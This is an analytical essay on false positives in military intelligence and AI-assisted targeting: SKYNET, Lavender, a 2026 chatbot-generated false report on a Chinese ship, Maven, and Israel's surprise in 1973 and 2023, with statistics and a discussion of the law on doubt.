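Ball's point about the couriers is harder to answer. The seven came from a known cluster, and the NSA's chart shows that their phone habits mostly grouped together. Training the program on six of them and then finding the seventh therefore shows that it could find another member of that group. Couriers with different habits might score no higher than anyone else, and Ball expected the program to miss them.

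Seven is also a very small number. The test in effect set the threshold at the score of the middle courier, and with so few to go by, the true share of similar couriers above that score could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 82%. The eight false alarms are nearly as uncertain. Even if the test was otherwise sound, they are compatible with anything from about 1,900 to 8,700 false positives nationwide. (One assumption made the program look slightly worse than it was. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, about two of them would turn up among 100,000 random phones, so one of the eight "false" alarms might have been real.)

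When the analysts added the extra training data, another measure in the slides, the mean reciprocal rank, fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. This measure is higher when a program places hidden couriers at the very top of its list. The extra data apparently moved the mid-ranked couriers up and the highest-ranked ones down. The analysts' closing slide nevertheless lists the 1/10 from the version without the extra data alongside the 0.008% from the version with it.

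Ball was milder when he wrote to SC Magazine, saying that random forests were a good method but the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and its checks inadequate. That is a fair summary of the slides, and the analysts called their own results preliminary.

### Whether anyone died because of a SKYNET score

Grothoff and Porup suggest that SKYNET may have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. They had some reason to suspect this, since Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata." But the slides describe a ranking of phones for further study and do not mention any strikes. A courier is also often more useful alive, because he may lead to the person whose messages he carries.

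The death toll is also evidence against an automatic kill list. Grothoff and Porup cite an estimate from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004. That is fewer than the 4,400 false positives alone from the better version of SKYNET, so the United States cannot have killed everyone flagged by even that version.

A high score might still have contributed to some deaths by drawing analysts' attention to people they then misjudged on other evidence. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers this use much more likely than selection by score alone. Grothoff and Porup concede that they do not know what happened to the people SKYNET flagged. The NSA did not respond to them, and Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* reported that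 the agency was not immediately available to comment.

The slides name one person, Ahmad Zaidan, who was Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His phone scored highest among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. Grothoff and Porup call him the highest-rated target overall, but the slide doesn't support that. Zaidan often visited dangerous regions to interview insurgents, so it is unsurprising that his travel resembled a courier's. The slide lists him as a "member of al-Qa'ida", but a journalist's travels are no evidence of membership. An analyst looking for phones that might lead to al-Qaeda's leaders could still reasonably have found the result useful.

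### What six Israeli officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call described Lavender, a program that their sources said the Israeli army used to select people for attack. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with the army's AI tools during the Gaza war. The Guardian had early access to the same officers' testimony, so its report, *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), does not independently confirm their account.

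The officers said that after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. Previously it had listed only senior commanders as targets, after officers had checked the evidence on each one. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it used Lavender to find them.

Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Like SKYNET, it learned the characteristics of known militants and searched for those characteristics in everyone else. It gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants.

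About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that about 90% had been marked correctly, and the army then approved Lavender for general use. The officers said that from then on they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to check that the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ), a smaller armed group, had no women members, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

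The officers also knew that Lavender sometimes wrongly marked police officers, civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname. According to the senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B., most of the system's errors came from phones that a militant had given to a son, a brother or someone else.

Listening for a man's voice would not catch those errors. If a militant gave his phone to his brother, Lavender would score the phone on the militant's past behaviour, the officer would hear a man, and software that tracked the phone would lead to the brother's home. The three steps would appear to agree because they all relied on the mistaken assumption that the militant still had the phone.

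One officer said that "mistakes were treated statistically". Another defended this, arguing that in war the army had no time to build a case against every junior militant and had to accept the margin of error. B. said he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief can distort a soldier's judgment, but the army had options other than relying on a grieving soldier or an unchecked score.

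Commanders also wanted more targets. On days when too few people had high enough scores, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold." The army often bombed these men at home, and two officers said that in the first weeks it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If a man was wrongly marked, the army could therefore kill his whole family and neighbours for no military gain.

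The testimony is not fully consistent. The officers said Lavender received general approval about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Another said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the home-tracking software a few weeks later. +972 Magazine attributes the deaths of thousands of uninvolved Palestinians to the program's decisions, but nobody has published a count of the strikes that relied on it. The magazine's evidence about how officers worked is much stronger than its evidence about how many people died as a result.

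### What Lavender's 10% measures

Lavender's reported 10% error is a share of the people it marked, while SKYNET's 0.18% and 0.008% are false-positive rates, so comparing them directly makes SKYNET look far more accurate than it was. The table gives comparable figures for both programs, assuming that Pakistan had 1,000 couriers and that the 10% error applied to all 37,000 people marked in Gaza.

| | SKYNET, better version | Lavender, as reported |
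|---|---|---|
| Phones or people examined | 55 million | 2.3 million |
| Flagged | 4,900 | 37,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 4,400 | 3,700 |
| False-positive rate | 0.008% | 0.16% |
| Share of those flagged who were innocent | 90% | 10% |

Lavender's false-positive rate of 0.16% is 20 times SKYNET's, but a much smaller share of its list is wrong because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan. The 0.16% depends on who is counted. If only adult men could realistically be listed, and they made up a quarter of the population, the rate among men who were not militants would be about 0.7%. The officers gave no detection rate for Lavender, so we can't tell how many militants it missed.

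The 10% comes from a sample, so it has some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people, for example, the true figure could plausibly be between 7% and 14%. How the staff decided who was a militant matters more. If they used the same phone data as Lavender, they could have repeated its errors without noticing.

The meaning of the 90% figure also depends on what the checkers were looking for. +972 Magazine says it referred to "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the other 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants, so many people were connected to it without being fighters. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He worried that this would make the program more likely to mark civilians.

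A rough check suggests that the definition made a real difference. If 90% of the 37,000 were fighters, Gaza had at least 33,300 fighters. According to The Guardian, American and Israeli estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 members. If the list contained 30,000 fighters, 19% of the people on it were wrongly included, and if it contained 25,000, 32% were. These figures may overstate the error, because the list also included members of PIJ and the estimates may have been low. But for the 90% figure to hold, Lavender would have had to find nearly every fighter in Gaza or count many non-fighters as fighters.

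Lowering the threshold would also have made the 10% error rate out of date. Suppose the staff checked a list of 20,000 people, and the army then lowered the threshold and added another 17,000. The added people would have lower scores and so, presumably, more errors. If 40% of them were civilians, the full list would contain 8,800 civilians, or 24%. Someone deciding whether to lower the threshold would need to know the error rate among the people it would add, but the sample would have measured only the rate on the original list.

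### The Israeli army's denial

The Israeli army rejected the report in a statement that the Guardian published in full as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army said some of the claims were baseless and others reflected a misunderstanding of its rules and of international law. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed militants it could attack.

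According to the statement, analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders must assess every strike for its military advantage and the expected harm to civilians. The army said it did not strike when the expected harm was excessive, and that most of its munitions were precision-guided. It also rejected "outright" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

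IDF (2024), a longer account that the army last updated in October 2026, describes the procedure. A trained analyst identifies a target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Under this procedure, being in the Lavender database cannot be the only basis for identifying someone as a terrorist. The army argues that such tools reduce errors because they give analysts more relevant information.

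Most of this denial concerns what the rules required, while the officers described what they did and said that the army had approved it. Both accounts could be accurate if the written procedure existed and people under pressure to produce targets cut it to 20 seconds. The IDF page gives no figures on how long reviews took, how many people analysts rejected or how often Lavender was wrong. Any of these would have been better evidence than a description of the procedure.

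The army's claim that it had no system for predicting who was a terrorist is the least convincing part of its denial. +972 Magazine obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. He described a tool that rated Palestinians by how closely they resembled known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also insisted that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing a tool other than Lavender, but the army's denial covered every system of that kind. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

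Outside researchers have had little new evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* said that nobody could fully check the claims without access to the army's systems. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, by the legal scholar Andersin (2025), still found the reports difficult to verify. It cites an Israeli official who said in 2023 that preparing a target took minutes, with "a few more minutes for human review". That is longer than 20 seconds but much shorter than the hours it had once taken. The army's 2026 update restates its procedures without supporting data.

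The officers' testimony deserves considerable weight because they had worked with these tools themselves, and some defended the practices they described, so they were not simply trying to discredit the army. But all six spoke anonymously to one journalist, and the 20-second figure comes from one man describing his own work. Their description of hurried checks is therefore more credible than any particular number in it.

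### The law on doubt

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires soldiers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified it, so for them the dispute is mainly about customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice.

When the SKYNET story appeared, the Pentagon's law-of-war manual rejected the presumption that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Just Security quotes the manual's argument that this presumption could demand "a degree of certainty that would not account for the realities of war". Commanders instead had to decide in good faith on the information they had. The Pentagon changed its position in 2023, and the manual now requires commanders to apply the presumption.

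The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the law of war, accepts that many states object to a strict version of the rule. In its reading, soldiers in doubt must carefully assess whether there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack". It adds that states have hardly addressed the question for conflicts against armed groups, where programs like SKYNET and Lavender are most useful.

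The law also uses narrower categories than the programs do. Soldiers may attack members of an organised armed group's fighting forces, and civilians only while they directly take part in hostilities. As Just Security points out, being a "terrorist" or belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. A program could correctly identify every employee of a Hamas ministry and still list mostly people whom the army may not lawfully attack.

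### Whether any error rate can be low enough

Just Security finds nothing inherently unlawful in using a probability as evidence. Informants and drone cameras also produce errors, and commanders have always had to act on uncertain information. The legal questions are how much weight a commander gives the score and how much doubt about a person's status the law permits. Just Security also warns that commanders who get used to such tools may come to treat a suspicious pattern of contacts as proof that someone is a fighter.

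Andersin is more sceptical of numbers. She argues that deciding whether a civilian is taking part in hostilities "is not a numerical" assessment, because it depends on what the person did and intended. A program can detect that someone behaves as militants do, but not why. She therefore wants commanders to make their own legal assessment of each person, and armed forces to accept fewer false positives in war than police do in peacetime. She also writes that a 0.1% false-positive rate in a group of 200,000 would mean 2,000 people wrongly identified. The correct figure is 200, and her mistake shows how easily people misjudge these rates.

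Andersin goes further in a shorter article for the Lieber Institute, *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. She argues that, if the officers' accounts are correct, it was unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths were foreseeable. She also thinks a 20-second check that the target was male could never satisfy the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. The army agrees that a database entry alone is not enough, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether analysts did the additional checks.

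Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, made a related argument about the 15 or 20 permitted civilian deaths. She told The Guardian that 15 deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that an army could not set one tolerable number for a whole category of targets and assume every strike within it was lawful. Her argument about bystanders applies equally well to mistaken identity, because a 10% error rate is an average across the whole list. Someone with a score just above the threshold is more likely to be a civilian than someone near the top, and an officer who learns that a phone has recently changed hands has a specific reason to doubt that target.

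No error rate, however low, can therefore satisfy the rule on doubt by itself. But the law does not require perfect knowledge, and a program that is right 90% of the time provides substantial evidence. A known error rate is most useful for deciding how much checking each case needs. If an army knows that one in ten of its targets is a civilian, and which kinds of civilians the program tends to include, it has good reason to look for those people before it attacks.

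The strongest defence of Lavender is that the army had no time for longer reviews. Armed forces must take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on time and staff. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 200 hours. Reviewing each for an hour would take 37,000 hours, which 200 analysts working ten hours a day could finish in less than three weeks. A review that caught 80% of the errors and wrongly rejected 5% of the militants would cut the number of civilians on the list from 3,700 to 740.

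Those review figures are hypothetical, and the army may not have had 200 analysts to spare. But the urgency came largely from commanders who wanted more targets. According to the officers, the men on Lavender's list were mostly junior, and the army preferred to attack them when they were at home with their families. The Patriot crew in Kuwait, by contrast, had about a minute to decide because they thought a missile was coming at them.

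## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components for a nuclear-weapons programme. The report, which an analyst had prepared with the help of a chatbot, was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A missile may leave a crew one minute to decide, but a merchant ship allows more time because it covers only about 360 nautical miles in a day at 15 knots.

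### From the cargo list to the boarding party

The analyst worked at Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces. The command's Pacific branch in Hawaii had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and the analyst asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynetnews's detailed summary of CNN's article, the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence from government databases and produced the false finding that the cargo included nuclear-weapon components. The analyst then used AI again, this time to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report.

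Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report more closely. They found that AI had been used to help produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so the boarding did not go ahead. Nobody has explained publicly why officials checked the report again then. If a procedure required it, a safeguard worked, though very late, but a similar report might get through next time if the check happened only because one officer was suspicious.

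The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports instead that the analyst gave the chatbot both the secret and the public material. A chatbot that retrieved secret intelligence by itself must have had access to a government network. If the analyst supplied the material, the chatbot could have been a public product on the internet, in which case typing secrets into it would itself have been a serious breach. CNN could not establish which kind of tool it was. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own systems are not necessarily very different from commercial ones, so a government tool might well have made the same mistake.

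### How much of this is established

Four unnamed people told CNN that the military had prepared to intercept the ship. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* attributes the detail about the boarding party to two people, but Ynetnews attributes it to all four. Many other outlets repeated the story within days, but they relied on CNN's article, so they don't independently confirm it. The four sources may not be independent of one another either, since they could all have read the same internal account.

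Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command answered CNN's questions. US Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). No official confirmation or denial appears to have followed. That is weak evidence about whether the story was true, because the Pentagon might stay silent about a secret operation in either case.

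CNN also could not find out what the ship was really carrying, which makes it hard to judge how understandable the mistake was. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the chatbot "invented" details of the cargo, while most accounts say that it misidentified real material. Some vacuum pumps and high-strength metal tubes, for example, are used in both ordinary factories and nuclear programmes. A hurried human might also mistake one use for the other, but adding an item that was never on the manifest would be much stranger.

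One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is a guess about what China would have done. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* goes further and says the military nearly attacked the ship, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* mentions World War III. The sources described preparations to board the ship. An armed boarding based on a false accusation would have caused a serious dispute with China, but a war would have required several more decisions by both sides.

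On 23 September, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported that Democratic lawmakers had written to defense officials, concerned that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it and that faulty AI-assisted operations may have resulted. The letter came five days after CNN's article, so the false report about the ship was probably one reason for it. No public inquiry into the episode appears to have begun, and in November *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting.

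### Why this was not like a sensor's false alarm

An engineer who installs a radar can choose a threshold, count the false alarms and tell the crew how often to expect one. None of CNN's sources described anything similar for the chatbot. Its error rate would also be harder to measure, because a radar repeats the same measurement millions of times, while analysts ask different questions, in different words, about different documents.

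Testers could still collect old manifests for ships that inspectors later searched, and count how many harmless cargoes the chatbot called nuclear. Suppose it wrongly flagged one harmless ship in 1,000 and caught every ship carrying nuclear-weapon components. If one ship in 100,000 carried them, only about 1% of the chatbot's alarms would be real. But if analysts asked only about ships already under suspicion, and one in 100 of those carried them, about 91% of the alarms would be real. This assumes the error rate stayed the same, which is as doubtful here as it was for SKYNET. An officer who received the report in the spring could not tell which case was closer to the truth.

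The chatbot's wording would not have helped reveal the error. A chatbot composes an answer by predicting which words are likely to come next, given the question and whatever documents it has. It can state something false in the same assured prose as something true, which specialists call a hallucination. If the analyst had asked how certain it was, an answer of "90%" would have been even less useful to an officer than a drone detector's confidence score, which developers can at least check against labelled images.

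The second use of AI then hid where the claim had come from. Decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as a sign of a reliable source, usually with good reason, because a trained person has normally weighed the evidence first. Here a program had put a conclusion that nobody had checked into that format. The ship, the manifest and the intercepted signals were presumably all real, so a reader who verified a few details could have become more confident in the conclusion. NORAD had a similar problem in 1980, when its line-test messages used the same format as a real attack warning. It would have taken almost no effort to add a line at the top of the report stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had confirmed it.

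Commanders are also more likely to see a chatbot's false alarms than its misses. If a chatbot mistakes weapon components for factory equipment, the analyst has nothing alarming to circulate, and the mistake may never be discovered.

Chatbots were already known to make false statements. Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the agencies thought of such tools as a "crazy, drunk friend". In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (3 April 2026), Hehir warned that a partly hallucinated intelligence assessment could feed into a targeting recommendation and win approval within seconds. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Like a failed polygraph, the false report was therefore a known false positive only in a limited sense, because the agencies knew that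 such errors happened but there is no sign that they knew how often.

### The acceleration strategy and the case for speed

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an "AI Acceleration Strategy", which aimed to remove barriers and give about three million military and civilian staff AI tools at every level of classification. Officials wanted faster decisions, partly because they feared falling behind China.

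The Pentagon later said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its platform for such tools, within five months and had entered tens of millions of prompts. The New Republic quotes the launch announcement as promising that staff could "conduct deep research, format documents" and analyse imagery. The analyst used AI for roughly the first two, although it is unclear whether the tool was GenAI.mil. At this scale, even very rare errors add up. If staff entered 30 million prompts and one in a million produced a false warning that somebody passed on, there would be 30 such warnings in five months.

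AI use grew faster than the rules for checking its output. US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence services were using different tools under different safety standards, with no single set of rules for verifying AI output. Veteran intelligence officials said that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to publish quickly, and that younger analysts seemed more inclined to trust it. One source said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster." GAO's October 2026 report also found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division was badly understaffed.

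Commanders have a serious argument for speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI tools sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react" (Common Dreams, *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people had previously moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That process was slow, and each transfer could introduce a mistake.

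But unless the ship was about to reach port, officials could have spent a few hours checking the manifest without losing the chance to board. They also had a strong reason to check, because either error would have done serious harm. If letting the components through were nine times as harmful as wrongly boarding a Chinese ship, the cost rule would justify boarding at a probability above 10%. Officials couldn't establish a probability that high from a claim with no known error rate. Before the aircraft took off, they should have asked the Hawaii office what its intelligence showed, which would have been worthwhile at almost any probability.

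Officials also point to human control. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Hegseth telling a Senate committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." People also made the decisions about the ship. They chose to ask the chatbot, circulated its answer, and prepared the operation, but their decisions depended on the accuracy of the report. Lyngaas found that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the steps before a strike. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the current approach as sprinting "as fast as we can with scissors".

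### Maven's output and the people who check it

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals to propose targets. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says it draws on more than 179 data feeds. The number of targets it could process rose from about 1,000 to about 5,000 a day after the military added large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

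These figures count targets processed, not strikes. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Somebody has to review the proposed targets, and seventeen reviewers working ten hours each can spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets. With 5,000 targets, they have two minutes for each, and the army would need five times as many reviewers to keep the review time at ten minutes. No public figure shows whether the number of reviewers has grown.

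Manson describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, told second-hand, and there is no count of how many of his targets were wrong. If nearly all of them were right, accepting nearly all of them was reasonable. But it was poor practice for spotting a wrong one, and later experiments on automation bias give some reason to worry that operators miss such errors.

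Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether the other 40% are false alarms, missed objects or vehicles given the wrong name. If 40% of 5,000 daily target proposals were wrong, reviewers would have to catch 2,000 errors a day. The true number could be much lower, because a proposal may rest on more than one piece of evidence. Military Times also says that Maven uses Anthropic's AI model Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike. These drafts can mislead in the same way as the formatted ship report, because they can look like the product of a legal review before any lawyer has examined the target.

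Two days before CNN's article appeared, witnesses at a congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), raised much the same concern. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. In the case of the ship, if CNN's sources are right, people had time to check and eventually did.

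### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

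The findings reported in the press are preliminary. According to the *New York Times*, American investigators concluded that US forces were responsible. People briefed on the inquiry told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. On this account, the missile hit the location its planners had chosen, and the false positive came from the data, which still showed the building as part of a military base.

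Nothing published so far shows that an AI program picked out the school. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that "humans — not AI" were to blame, because people had supplied Maven with outdated data. That suggests the target may have passed through Maven, but not that Maven found it. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified the school and whether a person had verified the target. Military Times reported later that month that they were still waiting for an official explanation. A US senator quoted in Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting, but that she needed to know for a fact. Her first statement is hard to reconcile with the account of Lyngaas's sources, who said that AI tools had flagged potential targets for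 commanders.

The Minab case could even support using more AI, if the military used it to check targets. The school had its own website and was active on social media, so a program that compared old target files with recent images and public records might have caught the error. The program would need testing like any other detector, and the military would have to record when it used AI. Hehir writes that when officials were asked about civilian deaths in American strikes in Iraq in 2024, the department replied that it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part.

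## When repeated false alarms lead to a missed attack: Israel in 1973 and 2023

Armed forces tend to act on less evidence after missing a threat, as NORAD did when it changed its radar filters and as Israeli officers say their army did with Lavender. After responding to false alarms, they may instead demand more evidence and then miss a real attack. Egypt and Syria surprised Israel on 6 October 1973, and Hamas did so on 7 October 2023. The warning signs each time resembled earlier ones that Israeli officers had seen without an attack following.

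Some doubt after a false alarm is reasonable, and a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much. If someone starts with no idea how reliable an alarm is, and the first *n* alarms are all false, the chance that the next one is real is 1 in *n* + 2, or 1 in 52 after 50 false alarms. But if being caught unprepared would do 1,000 times as much harm as going on alert for nothing, responding is worthwhile until the chance falls below about 1 in 1,000, which would take about 1,000 false alarms.

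### The alert of spring 1973

In April 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May to recover the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war under the code name Blue-White. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought an attack very unlikely. The army kept up its preparations until August, but no attack came. Estimates of the cost start at about $10 million.

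In the usual Israeli account, Egypt and Syria were about to attack in May 1973, and a partial call-up of reservists helped to deter them. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) rejects this account, citing minutes from government and general staff meetings. According to these records, Israeli leaders did not consider war imminent, and the army called up the reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. After the discussions, the government ordered preparations for a war at the end of the summer, which is close to when war came. The minutes deserve more weight than memoirs written after the disaster, but they can't establish what Egypt intended. If President Anwar Sadat had planned to attack in May and then postponed, the warnings were correct when Israel received them.

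### The surprise of October 1973

The signs in the autumn were much stronger. On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack. By early October Syria had about 850 tanks near the front on the Golan Heights, up from 250 six months earlier, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two in May. Egypt was massing troops along the Suez Canal for what it said was an exercise.

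On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, who ran the research division of military intelligence, told Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise and the risk of war was low. He reminded her that his branch had been right in May. Two days later, military intelligence circulated a long list of warning signs. By then five of its six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read its reports did not know that.

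*Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) describes how Elazar put the regular army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the front line. But most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and he did not call them up. Early the next morning, a well-placed Egyptian source warned that the attack would come that day. Meir approved a large call-up less than five hours before the attack began at about 2 p.m. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

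### Whether the spring alert caused the surprise

Shalev's reminder is good evidence that the spring alert affected what people believed in October. The alert had made the officers who dismissed the warnings look perceptive, but being right in May took very little skill, because someone who always predicted that nothing would happen would nearly always be right, as with Finley's tornadoes.

The Agranat Commission, the official Israeli inquiry, mostly blamed a fixed belief it called "the conception". Military intelligence held that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Zeira had dismissed the warnings in the spring, before the alert could have made him more sceptical, so he might well have dismissed the October warnings even if there had been no alert.

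According to Small Wars Journal, such a belief is hard to change from inside because analysts have built careers on it and commanders have organised their forces around it. But according to *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, the belief had already lost its basis in April, when Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt. Israeli leaders then accepted that war was possible. If that is right, the belief doesn't fully explain why they were so easily reassured in October. Part of the reason may be that an expensive alert had been followed by a quiet summer.

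The historian Uri Bar-Joseph, in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), places more of the blame on particular officers, above all Zeira. Israel had "special means" of collecting intelligence in Egypt, which Zeira did not activate because he feared the Egyptians would discover them. Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira let his superiors think they were working. Elazar would then have taken their silence as evidence of peace, when a detector that nobody has switched on is silent whatever the enemy does. (Zeira always defended his conduct.)

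Ilnai (2026) reports in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* that the head of Israel's signals-intelligence unit told the Commission he had pressed Zeira to use the special means. The Commission called the failure to use them a serious professional error and wrote that "the existence of the sources is not an end in itself."

Ynetnews traces Israeli nervousness about call-ups to 1959, when a radio announcement mobilising reservists caused panic. It says the next full call-up came in October 1973, but this omits the large mobilisation before the 1967 war. That mobilisation suggests that the 1959 embarrassment had not stopped Israel from calling up reservists. The alert of spring 1973 probably had a similar but somewhat larger effect, by helping Zeira's branch persuade others of what the branch already believed.

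### The night of 6 to 7 October 2023

Fifty years later, Israel's domestic security service, the Shin Bet, was watching for Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Hamas had given them to its elite Nukhba force so that fighters could communicate during a raid into Israel. According to *The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024), the Shin Bet could detect a card as soon as someone switched it on. At about 9 p.m. on 6 October 2023, dozens of the cards were switched on.

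Other signs followed during the night. Fabian, in *IDF identified Deif, other top Hamas commanders entering tunnels*, lists those that Israeli censors have since cleared for publication:

- At around midnight, the army learned that the underground emergency command centre of Mohammed Deif, who led Hamas's military wing, was in use.
- Other senior commanders also went into tunnels.
- Hamas members took the tarpaulins off rocket-launching shafts.
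- Anti-tank units were moving and making preparations.

Ynetnews' *October 7* reports that Israeli intelligence detected Deif himself entering a tunnel. According to Fabian's fuller account, a drone sent to check could not confirm that he was there, and the army established this only later.

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that the army's own inquiry found officers had a plausible explanation for each of five signs, usually that similar things had happened before. They also thought Hamas might fear assassinations, because details of an Israeli cabinet discussion about them had leaked. Together, the signs did not trigger even the lowest level of intelligence alert.

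Ynetnews criticises the officers for assessing the signs one at a time. Looking at them together would have helped, but the five signs don't count as five independent confirmations, because fear of assassination alone could have sent commanders underground and put rocket crews on alert. Suppose Hamas went on this kind of general alert once a year for a harmless reason and once every five years before an attack. Then one in six of these alerts would precede an attack, which is well above any sensible threshold for waking soldiers.

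The army took some precautions. Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* says the army requested two drones for the morning, moved a helicopter closer, raised the readiness of its rocket defences in the south, and recalled some commanders from home. But it did not raise the alert level of the 671 soldiers with the Gaza Division, which guarded the border. The attack began at 6:29 a.m., and 157 of those soldiers died that day. According to the army's figures in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, about 5,500 attackers entered Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251.

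### What the earlier signs had meant

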